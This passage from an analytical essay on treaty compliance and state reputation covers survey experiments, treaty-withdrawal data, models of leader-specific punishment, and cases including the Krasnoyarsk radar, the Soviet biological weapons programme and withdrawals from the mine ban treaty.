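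Kim (2019) tested this more directly with two surveys in late 2016, reported in *Reputation and Compliance with International Human Rights Law* in the *Journal of East Asian Studies*. Kim asked 1,098 Americans and 1,000 South Koreans about the same imaginary case, in which South Korea had promised the United States in a security treaty not to mistreat prisoners of war. Some respondents read that an independent monitoring body had found South Korea keeping the promise, while others read that the body had found it breaking the promise in its treatment of captured North Korean agents. Americans then said how likely South Korea was to keep a new treaty protecting historical artefacts in war, and South Koreans predicted how likely Americans would think this was.

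The breach lowered Americans' estimate of the chance of compliance with the artefacts treaty by 23.3 percentage points. South Koreans' estimate of American trust fell by 12.6 points. Kim warns against comparing the two figures directly, partly because the translation may have affected the answers.

Kim then compared groups that had all read about the breach but were considering different new treaties. The table shows how much more compliance they expected when the new treaty's subject was less closely related to prisoners.

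| Change in the subject of the new treaty | Americans' own expectation | What South Koreans thought Americans would expect |
|---|---|---|
| From prisoners of war to artefacts in war | +4.7 points | +5.9 points |
| From artefacts in war to trade tariffs | +10.0 points | +1.7 points (not statistically significant) |

Americans treated trade as separate from the laws of war, but South Koreans did not expect Americans to do so. One American explained that "the treatment of North Korean POWs is unrelated" to the new deal. A South Korean wrote that their country had already lost American trust, so a new treaty would make no difference.

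The American answers support Downs and Jones, but less strongly than they might seem to. If Americans would otherwise have trusted South Korea equally on artefacts and tariffs, the breach lowered their trust by 23.3 points on artefacts and by 13.3 points on tariffs, so more than half of the damage reached an unrelated field. They may have trusted South Korea more on tariffs to begin with, in which case the drop there was larger than 13.3 points. Kim did not ask about tariffs after a record of compliance, so the experiment cannot show how far trust on tariffs fell. Respondents' reasons suggest that many treated the fields as separate, but such explanations are weaker evidence than a comparison group would have been.

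The surveys are also a limited guide to how governments would react. The respondents were ordinary citizens, and the case was hypothetical. The American sample had too many liberals and too few Black and Hispanic respondents, although weighting the answers to correct for this did not change the results. The United States and South Korea are also close but unequal allies. Americans may have excused an ally's breach, and South Koreans may have worried more because they depend on American protection.

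A more recent experiment suggests that people would be less forgiving of a rival. Takei (2025), in *International Reputation Costs and Assurances*, asked 1,515 Americans to imagine a massive military build-up by either China or Japan in the 2030s. Half were also told that the build-up departed from the country's earlier commitment to peace or military restraint. This is close to a direct test of Blandford's argument about threatening breaches, since the build-up is the same and only the broken commitment differs. Learning of the broken commitment reduced the share who thought China likely to keep future commitments by 18 percentage points. For Japan the share fell by 5 points, which was not quite statistically significant, although a finer measure showed a clear drop.

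Takei asked about future commitments in general, so the results do not show how far distrust spreads from one field to another. They suggest that Kim's figures for an ally may understate the harm to a rival's reputation. But the broken promise did not significantly reduce Americans' willingness to work with either government. People may doubt a country's word and still want to deal with it, as Brewster would expect when they need its cooperation.

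Another survey experiment, *Domestic Sources of International Reputation*, supports the idea that a reputation carries over from one setting to another when the costs are similar. Respondents read differing accounts of a leader's past choices at home and abroad, then predicted whether the leader would stand firm in an international crisis. Domestic choices affected the predictions most when they were prominent and had costs similar to those of a crisis. But a reputation for standing firm is different from one for keeping agreements, since a leader who crushes protests may seem tough without seeming honest.

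### What happens after a state leaves a treaty?

Schmidt (2023), in *Damaged Relations*, studied withdrawals from multilateral treaties using United Nations records from 1945 to 2010, which show what governments do rather than what survey respondents say they expect. His main analysis covers 222 cases in which a state was the first to leave a treaty that continued without it. He counted how many of the departing state's existing treaties other states joined before and after its exit. He then compared the remaining members of the treaty it left with similar states that had never joined that treaty, matching them on trade, military power, democracy and past cooperation with the departing state.

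Over the seven years after an exit, the remaining members joined 7.9 percent fewer treaties with the departing state than the comparison group did. For a typical treaty with 25 members, this means about 29 fewer ratifications out of an expected 368. The members' behaviour had not changed noticeably before the exit, which makes it less likely that worsening relations caused both the exit and the decline.

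Some of the decline crossed into other fields. Schmidt grouped security and economic treaties together because leaving them directly harms the other members, and put human rights and environmental treaties in a second group. After a state left a treaty in the first group, the other members also joined fewer human rights and environmental treaties with it. Leaving a human rights or environmental treaty had a much weaker effect on security and economic cooperation. This fits Downs and Jones's guess that security and trade breaches do the widest damage, but it contradicts the view that effects across fields are almost unknown.

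The evidence about security agreements is weaker than these results suggest. Only 9 of the 222 exits were from security treaties, compared with 121 from economic ones. Because Schmidt combined the two, his test cannot show whether leaving an arms treaty harms trade cooperation. Some treaties also fall into both groups, and the effect across fields weakened when he removed them. Joining a large treaty is only a rough measure of trust in any one member, since a government may join because of the others.

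It is also doubtful that the damage was reputational. States outside the abandoned treaty did not reduce their cooperation with the departing state, although withdrawals are public and they could have drawn the same conclusion about it as the members did. Schmidt attributes this to governments learning mainly from their own dealings. The remaining members feel let down, have to defend the treaty in public, and bear the losses when cooperation ends.

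His main case is France's withdrawal in 1966 from a NATO agreement on the status of allied forces. President Johnson told American officials to avoid reprisals, but senior American and West German officials still sought to punish France with tougher terms in negotiations. Meanwhile, the Soviet ambassador in Paris said his country would be happy to sign an alliance or a non-aggression treaty with France. Moscow welcomed a split in NATO, so its offer is weak evidence of whether it trusted France. The allies' reaction looks more like anger and retaliation than a reassessment of France's reliability.

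Withdrawal is also usually lawful, and outsiders may take it as a sign that the state prefers leaving to cheating. Their lack of reaction to withdrawal therefore does not show that they would ignore a secret breach. Schmidt's data contain few unlawful exits and no cases in which a state stayed in a treaty but stopped complying, so they cannot show how outsiders would react to such a breach.

Schmidt's later article, *Treaty withdrawal and the development of international law* (2024), argues that an exit pushes the remaining members to reform the treaty but also damages relations, which hinders the development of other treaties. A state that leaves one agreement may therefore be worse off in another field even if nobody has changed their mind about whether it keeps its promises.

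### Can a mistaken fear make states comply?

A state decides whether to comply before it knows how others will react, so its decision depends more on the reaction it expects than on the one that follows. If segmentation halves the damage to A's reputation but A still expects to lose the full 8 units, A will keep to the missile cap, although it would cheat if it knew the loss would be only 4.

South Koreans in Kim's surveys seem to have made this kind of mistake about trade. Kim suggests that citizens who overestimate the damage may press their government to keep its treaties. Officials could make the same mistake. Kim cites Tang, who described a "cult of reputation" among leaders who worry constantly about their own country's reputation but do not judge other countries by their past behaviour. But Tang was writing about a reputation for standing firm in a crisis, and trade negotiators probably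 know better than the public what their foreign counterparts care about.

Public pressure can work only if citizens hear about the breach and their government has reason to listen to them. Fear of wide damage to reputation could also make things worse. A government that expects one admitted violation to ruin its standing everywhere has more reason to hide it, and may refuse to sign a demanding treaty it is not sure it can keep.

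Experience may also dispel a government's fear that a breach in one field will harm its reputation in others. A government that breaks an arms agreement and finds its trade talks unaffected will be harder to deter next time, and other governments can learn the same thing by watching.

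## Does a reputation belong to the state, the regime or the leader?

A bad reputation can last for decades, but the government that earned it may lose office within a few years. Brewster (2009), in *Unpacking the State's Reputation*, asks how far governments take account of damage to the state's reputation, and how much other states can infer about later governments from one government's breach. The answers depend partly on whether other states blame the leader, the country as a whole, or its regime, meaning its political institutions and the group that runs them.

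### A leader with four years left

Suppose that breaking the missile cap would damage A's reputation and cost A 2 units a year for twenty years, starting next year. With a discount factor of 0.9 a year, that loss is worth

2 × (0.9 + 0.9² + … + 0.9²⁰) ≈ 15.8 units today.

A leader who expects to leave office in four years, and does not care what happens afterwards, counts only the first four years of losses, which come to 6.2 units, or 39 percent of the total. If cheating brings an immediate gain of 10 units, the leader benefits from it even though A loses overall. A 50 percent chance of another four years in office would raise the loss he counts to 8.2 units, which is still less than the gain.

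In the first missile example, A complied because it expected cheating to gain it 30 units and lose it 32, 8 of them through its reputation. If A's leader counts only 39 percent of those 8 units, the expected loss falls to about 27 and he cheats. The losses from reciprocity and retaliation shrink less if B responds while A's leader is still in office.

In her shorter article on Guzman's book, Brewster adds that this concern for the future varies within a single term. An American president may care more about the country's reputation in his first year than when he is running for re-election. A political party may last longer than its leader, but it also has to win elections. A long time in office does not prove that a leader expected it. Gerhard Schröder governed Germany from 1998 to 2005, although most commentators expected him to lose in 2002. A dictator with firm support may expect to rule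 indefinitely and so protect the state's reputation, but one who faces a revolt may not look beyond the next few months.

The calculation probably overstates how short-sighted leaders are. Some care about how they will be remembered, and a minister who hopes to become the next leader has a reason to object to a breach. But these motives are weaker than the prospect of bearing the whole loss, so a theory that treats the state as one long-lived person will tend to overestimate how much reputation restrains it.

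### What do other states expect of the successor?

Brewster illustrates the second problem with the Bush administration's treatment of detainees at Guantánamo Bay, which many commentators said had damaged America's reputation for obeying international law. If other states blamed the administration, a new president with different views could repair the damage fairly easily. If they blamed the voters, repair would take several elections. If they blamed a constitution that gives presidents great freedom in wartime, repair might require a constitutional change or a long record of better conduct.

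In the earlier example of C's submarine treaty, A's breach lowered C's belief that A was reliable from 80 percent to 29 percent. Suppose A then has a new government, and C thinks there is some chance that it is the same type as the old one. If it is not, C considers the new government 80 percent likely to be reliable, as it did A before the breach.

| What C blames | Chance that the new government is the same type | C's belief that the new government is reliable | Value of the submarine treaty to C |
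|---|---|---|---|
| The former leader | 0% | 80% | 4.4 |
| Partly the leader, partly the voters | 50% | 54% | −0.2 |
| A's constitution | 100% | 29% | −4.9 |

Brewster argues that if a reputation belongs to the state, no single government can change it much, so concern for it gives a government little reason to comply. The reputation then predicts compliance without causing it. This seems right for a state whose record everyone knows well, but too strong for others. In the table's last row, A's character never changes, yet A loses the treaty after a single breach because C was unsure what that character was.

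A change of government can also make a state more reliable in one field and less reliable in another. Brewster imagines a Green party that wins an election and then keeps environmental treaties more carefully, but breaks a trade agreement that limits environmental rules. Its partners would learn about its policies from that breach, but little about its respect for law.

### Punishing the leader instead of the country

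Other states can hold a leader, rather than his country, responsible for cheating. *Trust and Cooperation Through Agent-specific Punishments* (McGillivray and Smith 2000) proposes that once a leader cheats, they refuse to cooperate with him until he leaves office, then start afresh with his successor. His citizens can therefore end the punishment by removing him.

In their model, two leaders play the repeated prisoner's dilemma. Each receives the same payoffs as his country, plus V for every period he stays in office. After each period, the citizens can replace their leader, which lowers their own payoff by K. K is small where they can vote him out and large where they would need an uprising.

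Consider the citizens first. If they keep a leader who has cheated, they receive P in every later period. If they replace him, they pay K once and receive R from the next period on. They replace him when

K ≤ δ(R − P) / (1 − δ)

With the payoffs used earlier (T = 5, R = 3, P = 1) and δ = 0.9, they will accept a loss of up to 18 units to remove him. McGillivray and Smith call a leader accountable if the loss from removing him is below this limit.

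An accountable leader who cheats gains T − R once but loses V in every later period. He complies when

δ ≥ (T − R) / (T − R + V)

If office is worth 10 units per period to him, he complies when δ is at least 2/12, or 0.17. Under permanent punishment of the whole country, δ had to be at least 0.5, even if B responded in the next period. In McGillivray and Smith's own example, which has a smaller temptation, the threshold falls from 1/2 to 1/11. Their strategy makes compliance easier whenever the leader values a period in office more than the difference between R and P.

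It also eases the problem of renegotiation. B can resume cooperation as soon as A's citizens have acted, so it doesn't have to hurt itself for 21 periods to make its threat work.

As a result, citizens may want their leader to cheat and then dismiss him for it. They profit if they lose less by removing him than the 2 units they gain from one period of cheating. The leader foresees the dismissal and refuses to cheat, even though cheating would be popular.

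Guisinger and Smith (2002), in *Honest Threats*, apply similar reasoning to diplomatic statements. In their model, governments believe a country or leader only while it has an unbroken record of honesty. If the record belongs to the leader, citizens have a reason to remove a leader caught bluffing, so diplomacy works better when leaders answer to their citizens.

### When does this fail?

The extra restraint disappears if it is too hard for citizens to remove their leader. In McGillivray and Smith's model, it disappears if even one of the two leaders is secure in office, because cooperation requires each to trust the other. The conditions for cooperation are then the same as when states punish the whole country. The extra restraint is therefore missing from most of the rivalries in which arms control matters, including those of the United States with Russia and China.

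A secure ruler's country may face a long punishment. After the 1991 Gulf War, the Gulf states cut economic ties with Jordan because King Hussein had refused to enforce sanctions on Iraq. When he died in February 1999, they quickly offered the new king money and trade, although his policies were hardly different. The case fits the theory's prediction that relations restart with a new leader, but eight years of punishment had neither changed Hussein's policy nor removed him. (The punishment was also largely a linkage penalty, not a loss of trust.)

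McGillivray and Smith cite the political scientist Robert Pape, who claims that foreign anger often raises an autocrat's standing at home. They reply that displays of support may only show that the autocrat is working harder to stay in power, but they accept that such rulers typically survive.

Citizens must also know that the punishment will end when the leader goes. According to a Hoover Institution essay that draws on the same research, American policy often failed to make this clear and so gave citizens less reason to act. NATO was more explicit about Yugoslavia in 1999. General Wesley Clark, NATO's military commander, said that world leaders would not readmit the country to the European community of nations, or give it the reconstruction aid it needed, while Slobodan Milošević remained president.

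A more serious weakness is that the model assumes a leader who complies can stay in office indefinitely. A president in his last period will leave whether he complies or not. If he cheats, his country receives 5 units instead of 3, and then returns to 3 per period under his successor, so neither he nor his country loses anything. If other states punished the whole country instead, his cheating would leave it worse off, which might matter to him. Starting afresh with every successor therefore lets outgoing leaders cheat without being punished, along with any leader who expects to be gone before the other side detects the breach.

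McGillivray and Smith admit that their main prediction, that accountable leaders who cheat will be removed, is hard to test directly, because accountable leaders will seldom cheat if the threat of removal works.

### Do observers distinguish leaders from states?

Most experiments on this question concern resolve, meaning a state's willingness to fight or stand firm in a crisis. Renshon, Dafoe and Huth (2018), in *Leader Influence and Reputation Formation in World Politics*, expected a reputation to belong mainly to whoever has the most influence over the decision. In August 2014 they asked 1,804 Americans about a territorial dispute between countries A and B. They randomly varied whether A had stood firm or backed down in earlier disputes, whether its current leader had been in charge then, whether that leader had "complete" or "very little" control over foreign policy, and which country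 was stronger. Respondents then estimated how likely A was to back down this time.

A second experiment, in February 2015, used a detailed scenario of a crisis between the United States and Iran. The table shows how much a record of standing firm raised the estimated chance that the country would do so again.

| | Countries A and B | United States and Iran |
|---|---|---|
| Average effect of having stood firm | 45 points | 34 points |
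| Extra effect if the same leader was in charge, and leaders have little control | 16 points | 5 points |
| Extra effect if the same leader was in charge, and leaders have great control | 24 points | 11 points |

The record still mattered a great deal after a change of leader. In the first experiment, when leaders had complete control, it raised the estimate by 51 points under the same leader and by 28 under a new one. Renshon and colleagues also report an effect of 38 points under a new Iranian leader, which is hard to reconcile with an average of 34 because the effect was supposed to be larger when the leader stayed.

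In these experiments, "country" covers everything that outlasts a leader, including the ruling party, the constitution and the habits of the army, so the results do not separate the state's reputation from the regime's.

*How Contextual Factors Influence Leader-Specific Reputations* reports an experiment with a different result. Respondents judged a new leader's resolve independently of what the predecessor had done. The results may differ because Renshon and colleagues told respondents almost nothing about a new leader except the country's record, so the record was the best guide they had. Once a new leader starts making statements and decisions, observers may rely on those instead.

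Observers may also judge a leader by his conduct at home. Goldfien, Joseph and McManus (2022), in *The Domestic Sources of International Reputation*, showed 1,878 respondents five profiles each of possible leaders of a fictional country, Arcadia. The profiles varied in whether the leader had seized power in a coup, repressed protesters violently, refused to compromise on health care, given a controversial speech, and fought in an earlier crisis. Respondents predicted whether he would send his navy to confront an American blockade. They were more likely to expect him to fight if he had used violent repression, and the effect was about as large as that of having fought in an earlier crisis that threatened war. A supplementary experiment, however, did not find that any single domestic choice mattered that much. A leader can therefore bring a personal reputation to his first foreign crisis.

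Records of real disputes suggest that reputations belong to both leaders and regimes. Wu and Wolford (2018), in *Leaders, States, and Reputations*, found that when states could reasonably expect further disputes, military disputes were especially likely to escalate to the use of force soon after a change of leader or regime, and less likely to do so over time. One explanation is that rivals do not yet know how resolute a new leader is, and the leader has a reason to establish a reputation early. Wolford (2007) had modelled this danger in *The Turnover Trap*.

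Some successions create more uncertainty than others. In *Same as the Old Boss?*, Wu, Licht and Wolford studied strategic rivals from 1918 to 2007. They expected the greatest danger from democratic leaders with no ties to their predecessor's supporters, and from autocrats who inherit their predecessor's supporters. If a reputation belonged only to the state, it should not matter who supported the new leader.

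### From willingness to fight to keeping agreements

These results can't simply be applied to treaties, because a leader who stands firm in crises may be more likely to break an arms agreement. Repressing protesters might make a leader look willing to fight, but it reveals little about whether he would let inspectors into a missile factory. For treaties, the corresponding evidence would be whether he obeys courts that rule against him or keeps bargains with his opponents.

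The reasoning about influence does carry over to agreements. If one person decided to cheat, other states can learn more from his departure than if the army and the ruling party also wanted the missiles. But the relative size of leader and country effects may be quite different for agreements, since ministries and legislatures have a larger part in carrying out a ten-year treaty than in deciding whether to back down in a crisis.

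There is less direct evidence about agreements. War on the Rocks, an online security magazine, summarises research finding that countries that keep their alliance commitments attract more partners and get better terms. This supports the idea that countries have reputations, but does not show how much of a country's reputation survives a change of leader. Renshon and colleagues cite earlier work in which cooperation often resumed after a leader left office. They also cite studies of trade relations and economic sanctions in which the leader's identity mattered more under authoritarian governments.

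The problem with leader-specific punishment is that blaming the leader personally makes most sense where he decides almost everything, which is usually where citizens find it hardest to remove him.

### What outlasts a government?

Observers have long tried to work out how much of a country's conduct will outlast its leader. In 1956, when the Soviet leadership began to denounce Stalin, American officials wondered whether his successors hoped to gain respectability abroad by breaking completely with the past. Four years later, officials judged that Khrushchev did not have Stalin's arbitrary control, which made the rest of the Soviet system a better guide to what he would do.

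Bureaucracies are one reason for continuity, because the officials who plan forces and interpret treaties often keep their posts when ministers change. Leaders from the same schools or party may also think alike. A new leader inherits the same neighbours and rivals, and therefore many of the same reasons to want a banned weapon. If Russia wanted the 9M729 because of missiles in countries near its borders, a new president would have wanted it too. A regime that breaks sharply with the past removes some of this continuity, which is why Downs and Jones treat it almost like a new state, but the country still has the same neighbours.

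Constitutions determine how easily a new leader can reverse policy. The US Constitution requires two-thirds of the Senate to consent to a treaty, but presidents have withdrawn from treaties without asking the Senate. A president can therefore leave a treaty much more easily than a successor can negotiate and ratify a new one.

### What have American reversals done to partners' trust?

The United States has repeatedly changed direction on international agreements since 2017. It left the 2015 nuclear agreement with Iran in 2018. It left the Paris climate agreement in 2020, rejoined in 2021 and left again in January 2026. Trump also withdrew from the Open Skies arms control treaty, and Biden declined to rejoin. Biden extended New START, another arms control treaty, but Trump let it expire without formally answering Putin's offer to keep its limits.

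Withdrawal is not a breach if the agreement allows it, and each president could say that he had kept his own promises. But a partner who wants a lasting agreement also has to consider the next president. If each election has a 30 percent chance of producing a president who will leave, an agreement has a 34 percent chance of surviving three elections. Partners may attribute one reversal to an unusual leader, but if policy keeps changing with control of the White House, they have more reason to blame the voters or the constitution, and a friendly new president can do less to reassure them.

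In talks with the Biden administration, Iran asked for a guarantee that no later president would abandon a restored nuclear agreement, but Biden could not give one. The request also suited a government that wanted better terms, but it addressed a real problem.

The evidence from Russia in 2025 and 2026 is harder to interpret. Moscow had blamed the Biden administration for Russia's suspension of New START, and Putin made his offer eight months after Trump returned to office, which looks like a fresh start with a new leader. The offer would also have expired well before the end of Trump's term, so Russia did not need to trust his successor. But it required little trust in anyone, since either side could drop the limits at will. Trump's failure to answer was enough to explain why Moscow later saw no point in further initiatives, whatever it thought of American promises in general.

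New START is also evidence against the most pessimistic view of American reliability. It lasted through four presidential elections, and once its numerical limits took effect in February 2018, the United States kept to them under Trump and Biden, even after Russia stopped inspections. A partner judging from that record would give a treaty in force a fair chance of surviving a change of president, but would be less confident that the next president would renew it.

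## Does reputation still restrain a state when its vital security is at stake?

New START survived three changes of president, but in those years the United States had no pressing need to exceed its limits. Reputation may restrain a government less when it thinks a vital interest is at stake, meaning one on which its survival or basic security depends. People who doubt that reputation can restrain such a government may think that a breach hardly damages the state's reputation, because everyone understands why a threatened state would cheat, or that the damage is real but smaller than the gain.

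If A expects B to invade and breaking the missile cap is worth 100 units to A, it will break the cap whether the damage to its reputation is 2 units or 40. But if the danger eases and the extra missiles are worth only 30 units, A will keep to the cap if the damage would be 40 units, but not if it would be 2. The size of the reputational loss can therefore decide whether a state keeps an agreement when less is at stake.

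### What can others learn from a breach in an emergency?

In Guzman's model, a state that breaks an agreement to protect its vital security loses little reputation, because everyone expected the breach. Downs and Jones's theory, by contrast, implies that when a state breaks a treaty it values highly, other states have reason to doubt its commitment to almost every lesser agreement that comes under the same pressure.

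The earlier rebellion raised A's costs by somewhere between 0 and 12 units. In a normal year, A's border agreement with a small neighbour was worth 2 units to it, its missile agreement with B was worth 5, and its submarine agreement with C was worth 9. The table shows the chance that A's costs have risen enough to make it break each agreement.

| What the others know | Border agreement | Missile agreement | Submarine treaty |
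|---|---|---|---|
| There is a rebellion | 83% | 58% | 25% |
| A has broken the border agreement | Broken | 70% | 30% |
| A has broken the missile agreement | 100% | Broken | 43% |
| A has broken the submarine treaty | 100% | 100% | Broken |

B and C have little new reason to worry if A breaks only the border agreement, but if A breaks the submarine treaty, B and the small neighbour can be certain that A will break its agreements with them too.

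The two theories disagree because they make different assumptions about what others know beforehand. Guzman assumes that observers already know how much A would have to sacrifice. If everyone could see that the rebels had reached the capital and that A's sacrifice had grown by 10 units, all three partners would have given up on A before the breach, and the breach would do no further harm. But governments usually hide how threatened they feel and what they plan to do about it, so other states will rarely be that well informed.

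In Downs and Jones's theory, a state breaks a treaty it values highly only under great pressure, so it has a lot to gain, but it also makes many partners doubt it at once. The theory therefore gives more support to the view that the gain outweighs the loss of reputation than to the view that the loss is small.

A list of breaches cannot show how often reputation prevented one, because states mostly cheat when they expect to gain from it. Violators' later losses are better evidence of whether the damage to their reputations was small.

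### The radar at Krasnoyarsk

The Soviet Union broke the ABM Treaty by building a radar at Krasnoyarsk, and its reason was hardly vital. A lawful site, such as Norilsk in the far north, had brutal weather and no infrastructure, so the defence minister and the General Staff chose an inland site, with a cover story about tracking objects in space. Michael Krepon's *Krasnoyarsk* (Arms Control Wonk, 2019) draws on a book by two former Soviet arms control experts, who wrote that money decided the matter and that nobody imagined the political trouble that followed. If so, concern for reputation could not have prevented the breach, because the officials who approved the radar did not expect it to harm the country's reputation.

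The United States still signed a major treaty with the Soviet Union after the breach. On 2 December 1987 President Reagan sent Congress a report that again accused the Soviet Union of violating the ABM Treaty, the Biological Weapons Convention and other agreements, according to a White House statement in the Reagan Library (1987). That February the Senate had passed a resolution, by 93 votes to 2, calling Soviet violations an important obstacle to acceptable new agreements, according to a longer Reagan Library document also dated 2 December. Six days after the report, Reagan and Gorbachev signed the INF Treaty. The Senate approved it in May 1988 by 93 votes to 5.

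Moscow had more difficulty in the talks on long-range nuclear weapons and missile defence. In the United States' *Unilateral Statement Following ABM Treaty Review* (1988), American officials said that the radar made new agreements in either field impossible, and that even a complete halt to construction would not be enough. A month later, in *Next Steps on Resolving Krasnoyarsk*, Nitze and Timbie advised the secretary of state that the Soviet Union should have to destroy both antennas and the buildings that carried them, but might keep the power supply. In return, they proposed offering little more than a statement of satisfaction with the ABM Treaty.

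In October 1989 the Soviet foreign minister, Eduard Shevardnadze, admitted to parliament that the radar had violated the treaty. According to the Los Angeles Times' *Soviets Switch Stance, Admit Treaty Violation* (1989), he also acknowledged that the radar had made Washington wary of further agreements with Moscow, and said that dismantling it would open the way to a treaty on strategic arms. The Los Angeles Times' *Big Radar Station Being Dismantled* (1990) reported that demolition had begun by the following May. The two presidents signed START in July 1991.

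Because of the breach, Moscow lost an expensive radar and probably waited longer for a treaty that Gorbachev wanted. How much longer is uncertain, because the two sides were also quarrelling over American plans for missile defences in space. Damage to Moscow's reputation does not explain all of these losses. Washington wanted the radar gone partly because it could help to run a nationwide missile defence, which would have worried Washington even if it had trusted every Soviet promise.

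Distrust seems to have played some part. Reagan argued that nobody could have confidence in agreements if a country chose which provisions to obey, and after Shevardnadze's speech a senior State Department official said that Soviet candour had increased American confidence. But the United States also judged Soviet compliance treaty by treaty. In December 1988 the White House reported that the Soviet Union had corrected, or was correcting, its violations of the new INF Treaty (Reagan Library, 1988).

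### The Soviet biological weapons programme

That December statement also repeated the charge that Moscow was violating the Biological Weapons Convention of 1972, which bans developing, making and storing such weapons. Yet it treated only the radar violation as an obstacle to new strategic treaties. Germ weapons were surely the more serious matter, but satellites could photograph the radar, which also bore directly on the nuclear balance, while the evidence about germ weapons was easier to deny.

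The accusation was true. Soon after signing the convention, the Soviet Union had begun expanding a huge secret programme under the cover of a civilian organisation called Biopreparat. In October 1989, the month of Shevardnadze's confession about the radar, a senior Biopreparat scientist named Vladimir Pasechnik defected to Britain and described the programme's scale. The American and British governments pressed Gorbachev in private but said little in public, and the United States still signed START.

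President Boris Yeltsin admitted the programme in 1992, after the Soviet Union dissolved. In January 1993 Russia and the United States signed START II, and both signed a new convention banning chemical weapons. American money later helped former weapons laboratories take up civilian research. The lasting damage was mostly in the biological field. Russia agreed in 1992 to let American and British experts visit its laboratories, but the visits ended in the mid-1990s without reaching the main military sites. In the 2020s the United States was still accusing Russia of keeping an offensive programme.

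This is weaker evidence than it first appears that states suffer little for breaching a security agreement. When Pasechnik defected, the two governments that knew most kept the details from other states, which therefore had little new reason to lower their opinion of Moscow. By the time the facts were public, Yeltsin could blame a regime that no longer existed. The United States also needed Moscow's cooperation to reduce the thousands of nuclear weapons aimed at American cities. It could distrust Russian promises about biological weapons and still sign a nuclear treaty that provided for inspections.

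The case is also weak evidence of whether fear for its reputation would have restrained the Soviet Union if it had expected to be caught. The convention had no inspectors, and the programme stayed largely hidden for well over a decade.

### Leaving the mine ban treaty

Five European states, by contrast, recently withdrew openly from the Ottawa Convention of 1997, which bans anti-personnel mines. Estonia, Latvia and Lithuania left on 27 December 2025, Finland on 10 January 2026 and Poland on 20 February 2026. All five border Russia, which never joined the convention. After Russia invaded Ukraine, they came to see mines as a way to slow an attack. They gave the six months' notice that the convention requires, so their withdrawals were lawful.

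The exits do not show what the five governments would have lost by breaching the convention, but they suggest that the governments expected to gain more in security than they would lose by leaving. Humanitarian organisations and some other parties to the convention criticised them. Their NATO allies, which have their own reasons to want stronger defences on the Russian border, do not appear to trust them any less. It is too early to rule out other losses, because the decline in cooperation that Schmidt measured after treaty exits built up over seven years.

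The pattern of exits fits Downs and Jones's theory quite well. Lithuania had already left the convention on cluster munitions in March 2025, also because of the Russian threat. Other parties to weapons bans might reasonably wonder which treaty that threat will undermine next, but the exits give nobody a reason to doubt that Lithuania will keep its trade agreements.

Concern for their reputations may also have influenced how the five left. Under the Ottawa Convention, a state that is at war when its notice expires remains bound until the war ends. A government that cared nothing for its record could have stayed in and ignored the ban once war began. The five instead left while they could do so lawfully, and said they would continue to respect the law that protects civilians. They also had a practical reason to leave before a war, since the convention bans making and storing mines and they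 needed time to do both.

Ukraine could not leave in this way because it was already at war. In July 2025 it announced it was suspending the convention, although the text has no provision for suspension. Several other parties objected, but European parties continued to arm Ukraine. Guzman's model would predict this mild reaction, since everyone could see the emergency.

### Do states keep their promises when that means going to war?

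Defence alliances offer a harder test, because a state may have to risk its own security to keep its word. Early studies suggested that allies joined each other's wars only about a quarter of the time. Leeds, Long and Mitchell (2000), in *Reevaluating Alliance Reliability*, pointed out that many treaties apply only in particular circumstances. The Southeast Asia Treaty Organization, for example, obliged the United States to act only against communist aggression, so the treaty did not require the United States to defend Pakistan against India in 1971. Leeds and her co-authors compared states' actions with their specific promises and found that states honoured 74.5 percent of the alliances tested by war between 1816 and 1945.

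Later estimates are lower. Berkemeier and Fuhrmann extended the data to 2003 in *Reassessing the fulfillment of alliance commitments in war* (2018) and found that states had kept their commitments half the time. For defence pacts the figure was 41 percent, and compliance was much worse after the Second World War than before. Chiba, Johnson and Leeds estimate in *What Does it Mean to be a Reliable Ally?* (2025) that states honoured about two-thirds of the alliances invoked by war over two centuries. They also find that states were less reliable after 1945, especially in alliances with many members, but attribute the low figure for those alliances to a few closely related cases.

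Any of these figures may understate how reliable allies are. Storm (2023), in *Measuring alliance reliability*, was puzzled that Berkemeier and Fuhrmann's data show the United States honouring none of its alliance commitments after 1945, although most of its alliances have endured. One explanation is that the data cover only alliances confronted by a war between states, which leaves out any alliance that deters every attack. An enemy also has more reason to attack a country whose allies it expects to stay out, so the alliances tested by war tend to be the less reliable ones.

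The data also count only direct participation in a war as support. During the 1958 crisis over islands held by Taiwan, the US Navy escorted supply ships but did not join the fighting. Storm questions whether it makes sense to call that a violation.

The figures could also overstate the effect of the promise. Some states that fought beside an ally would have done so without a treaty because they feared the same enemy. A rate of 50 or 75 percent therefore cannot measure how strongly reputation restrains states, though it does show that many governments break important security promises despite any harm to their reputations.

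Leeds (2003), in *Alliance Reliability in Times of War*, finds that major powers and non-democracies break their alliances more often, and argues that they lose less by doing so. Changes in a state's power or in how it makes policy also predict violations. Nieman and Gibler put more weight on the strategic environment than on democracy or shared values, and find that allies are more likely to abandon their commitments where that environment is more dangerous. Both findings are what we would expect if governments weigh the loss from a breach against the gain. They fit less well with the idea that governments either always or never care about their word.

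### What happens to an ally that breaks its word?

Breaking a vital promise appears to do real damage to a state's reputation, since its later partners treat it differently from other states. Narang and LeVeck review several studies of this in *International reputation and alliance portfolios* (2019). Gibler found in 2008 that states which had honoured their commitments were more likely to find new allies. Crescenzi and colleagues found in 2012 that past violations affect a state's chance of forming an alliance, though the effect fades over time. Mattes found, also in 2012, that partners of previously unreliable states write more precise treaties, tie them to other issues and build more military institutions into them.

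Narang and LeVeck draw on finance to explain why any state would ally with an unreliable one. Investors limit risk by holding many assets instead of one. Similarly, a state whose only ally deserts it may have to fight alone, but one desertion does less harm to a state in an alliance of ten.

One study counted 71 violations of two-party alliances between 1919 and 1989, out of 272 alliances. It then looked at which kind of offensive or defensive alliance a state joined next. Each past violation made a state about 4 percent more likely to enter an alliance with several members instead of one with a single partner. States with unreliable partners also signed more alliances, apparently as insurance.

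These effects are modest. Adding a state's record of violations to Narang and LeVeck's statistical model improved its explanatory power by only about one percentage point, from roughly 30 percent. The measure is also crude, because a state that fought for its allies and one whose allies never called on it both count as having clean records. Narang and LeVeck try to correct for this by controlling for how active and powerful each state was.

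They also find that less reliable alliance members tend to be militarily stronger, and they interpret the extra strength as compensation for the extra risk. But Leeds found that major powers break alliances more often. The same correlation would appear if strong states cheated more and their partners had to accept it. Brewster's point about needing the violator applies here too, since a country threatened by a great power may have only one other great power to turn to.

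The alliance studies support the view that a state does lose something by breaking an agreement, but often less than it gains. Violators still find partners, though with more difficulty and on different terms. Nor is the loss automatic. Henry, in *Reliability and Alliance Interdependence*, argues that if the United States abandoned one ally, others might welcome it if they feared a wider war more than being abandoned themselves. They would be judging whether American policy served their own security rather than whether Washington always keeps its word.

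### Why a reputation for standing firm is different

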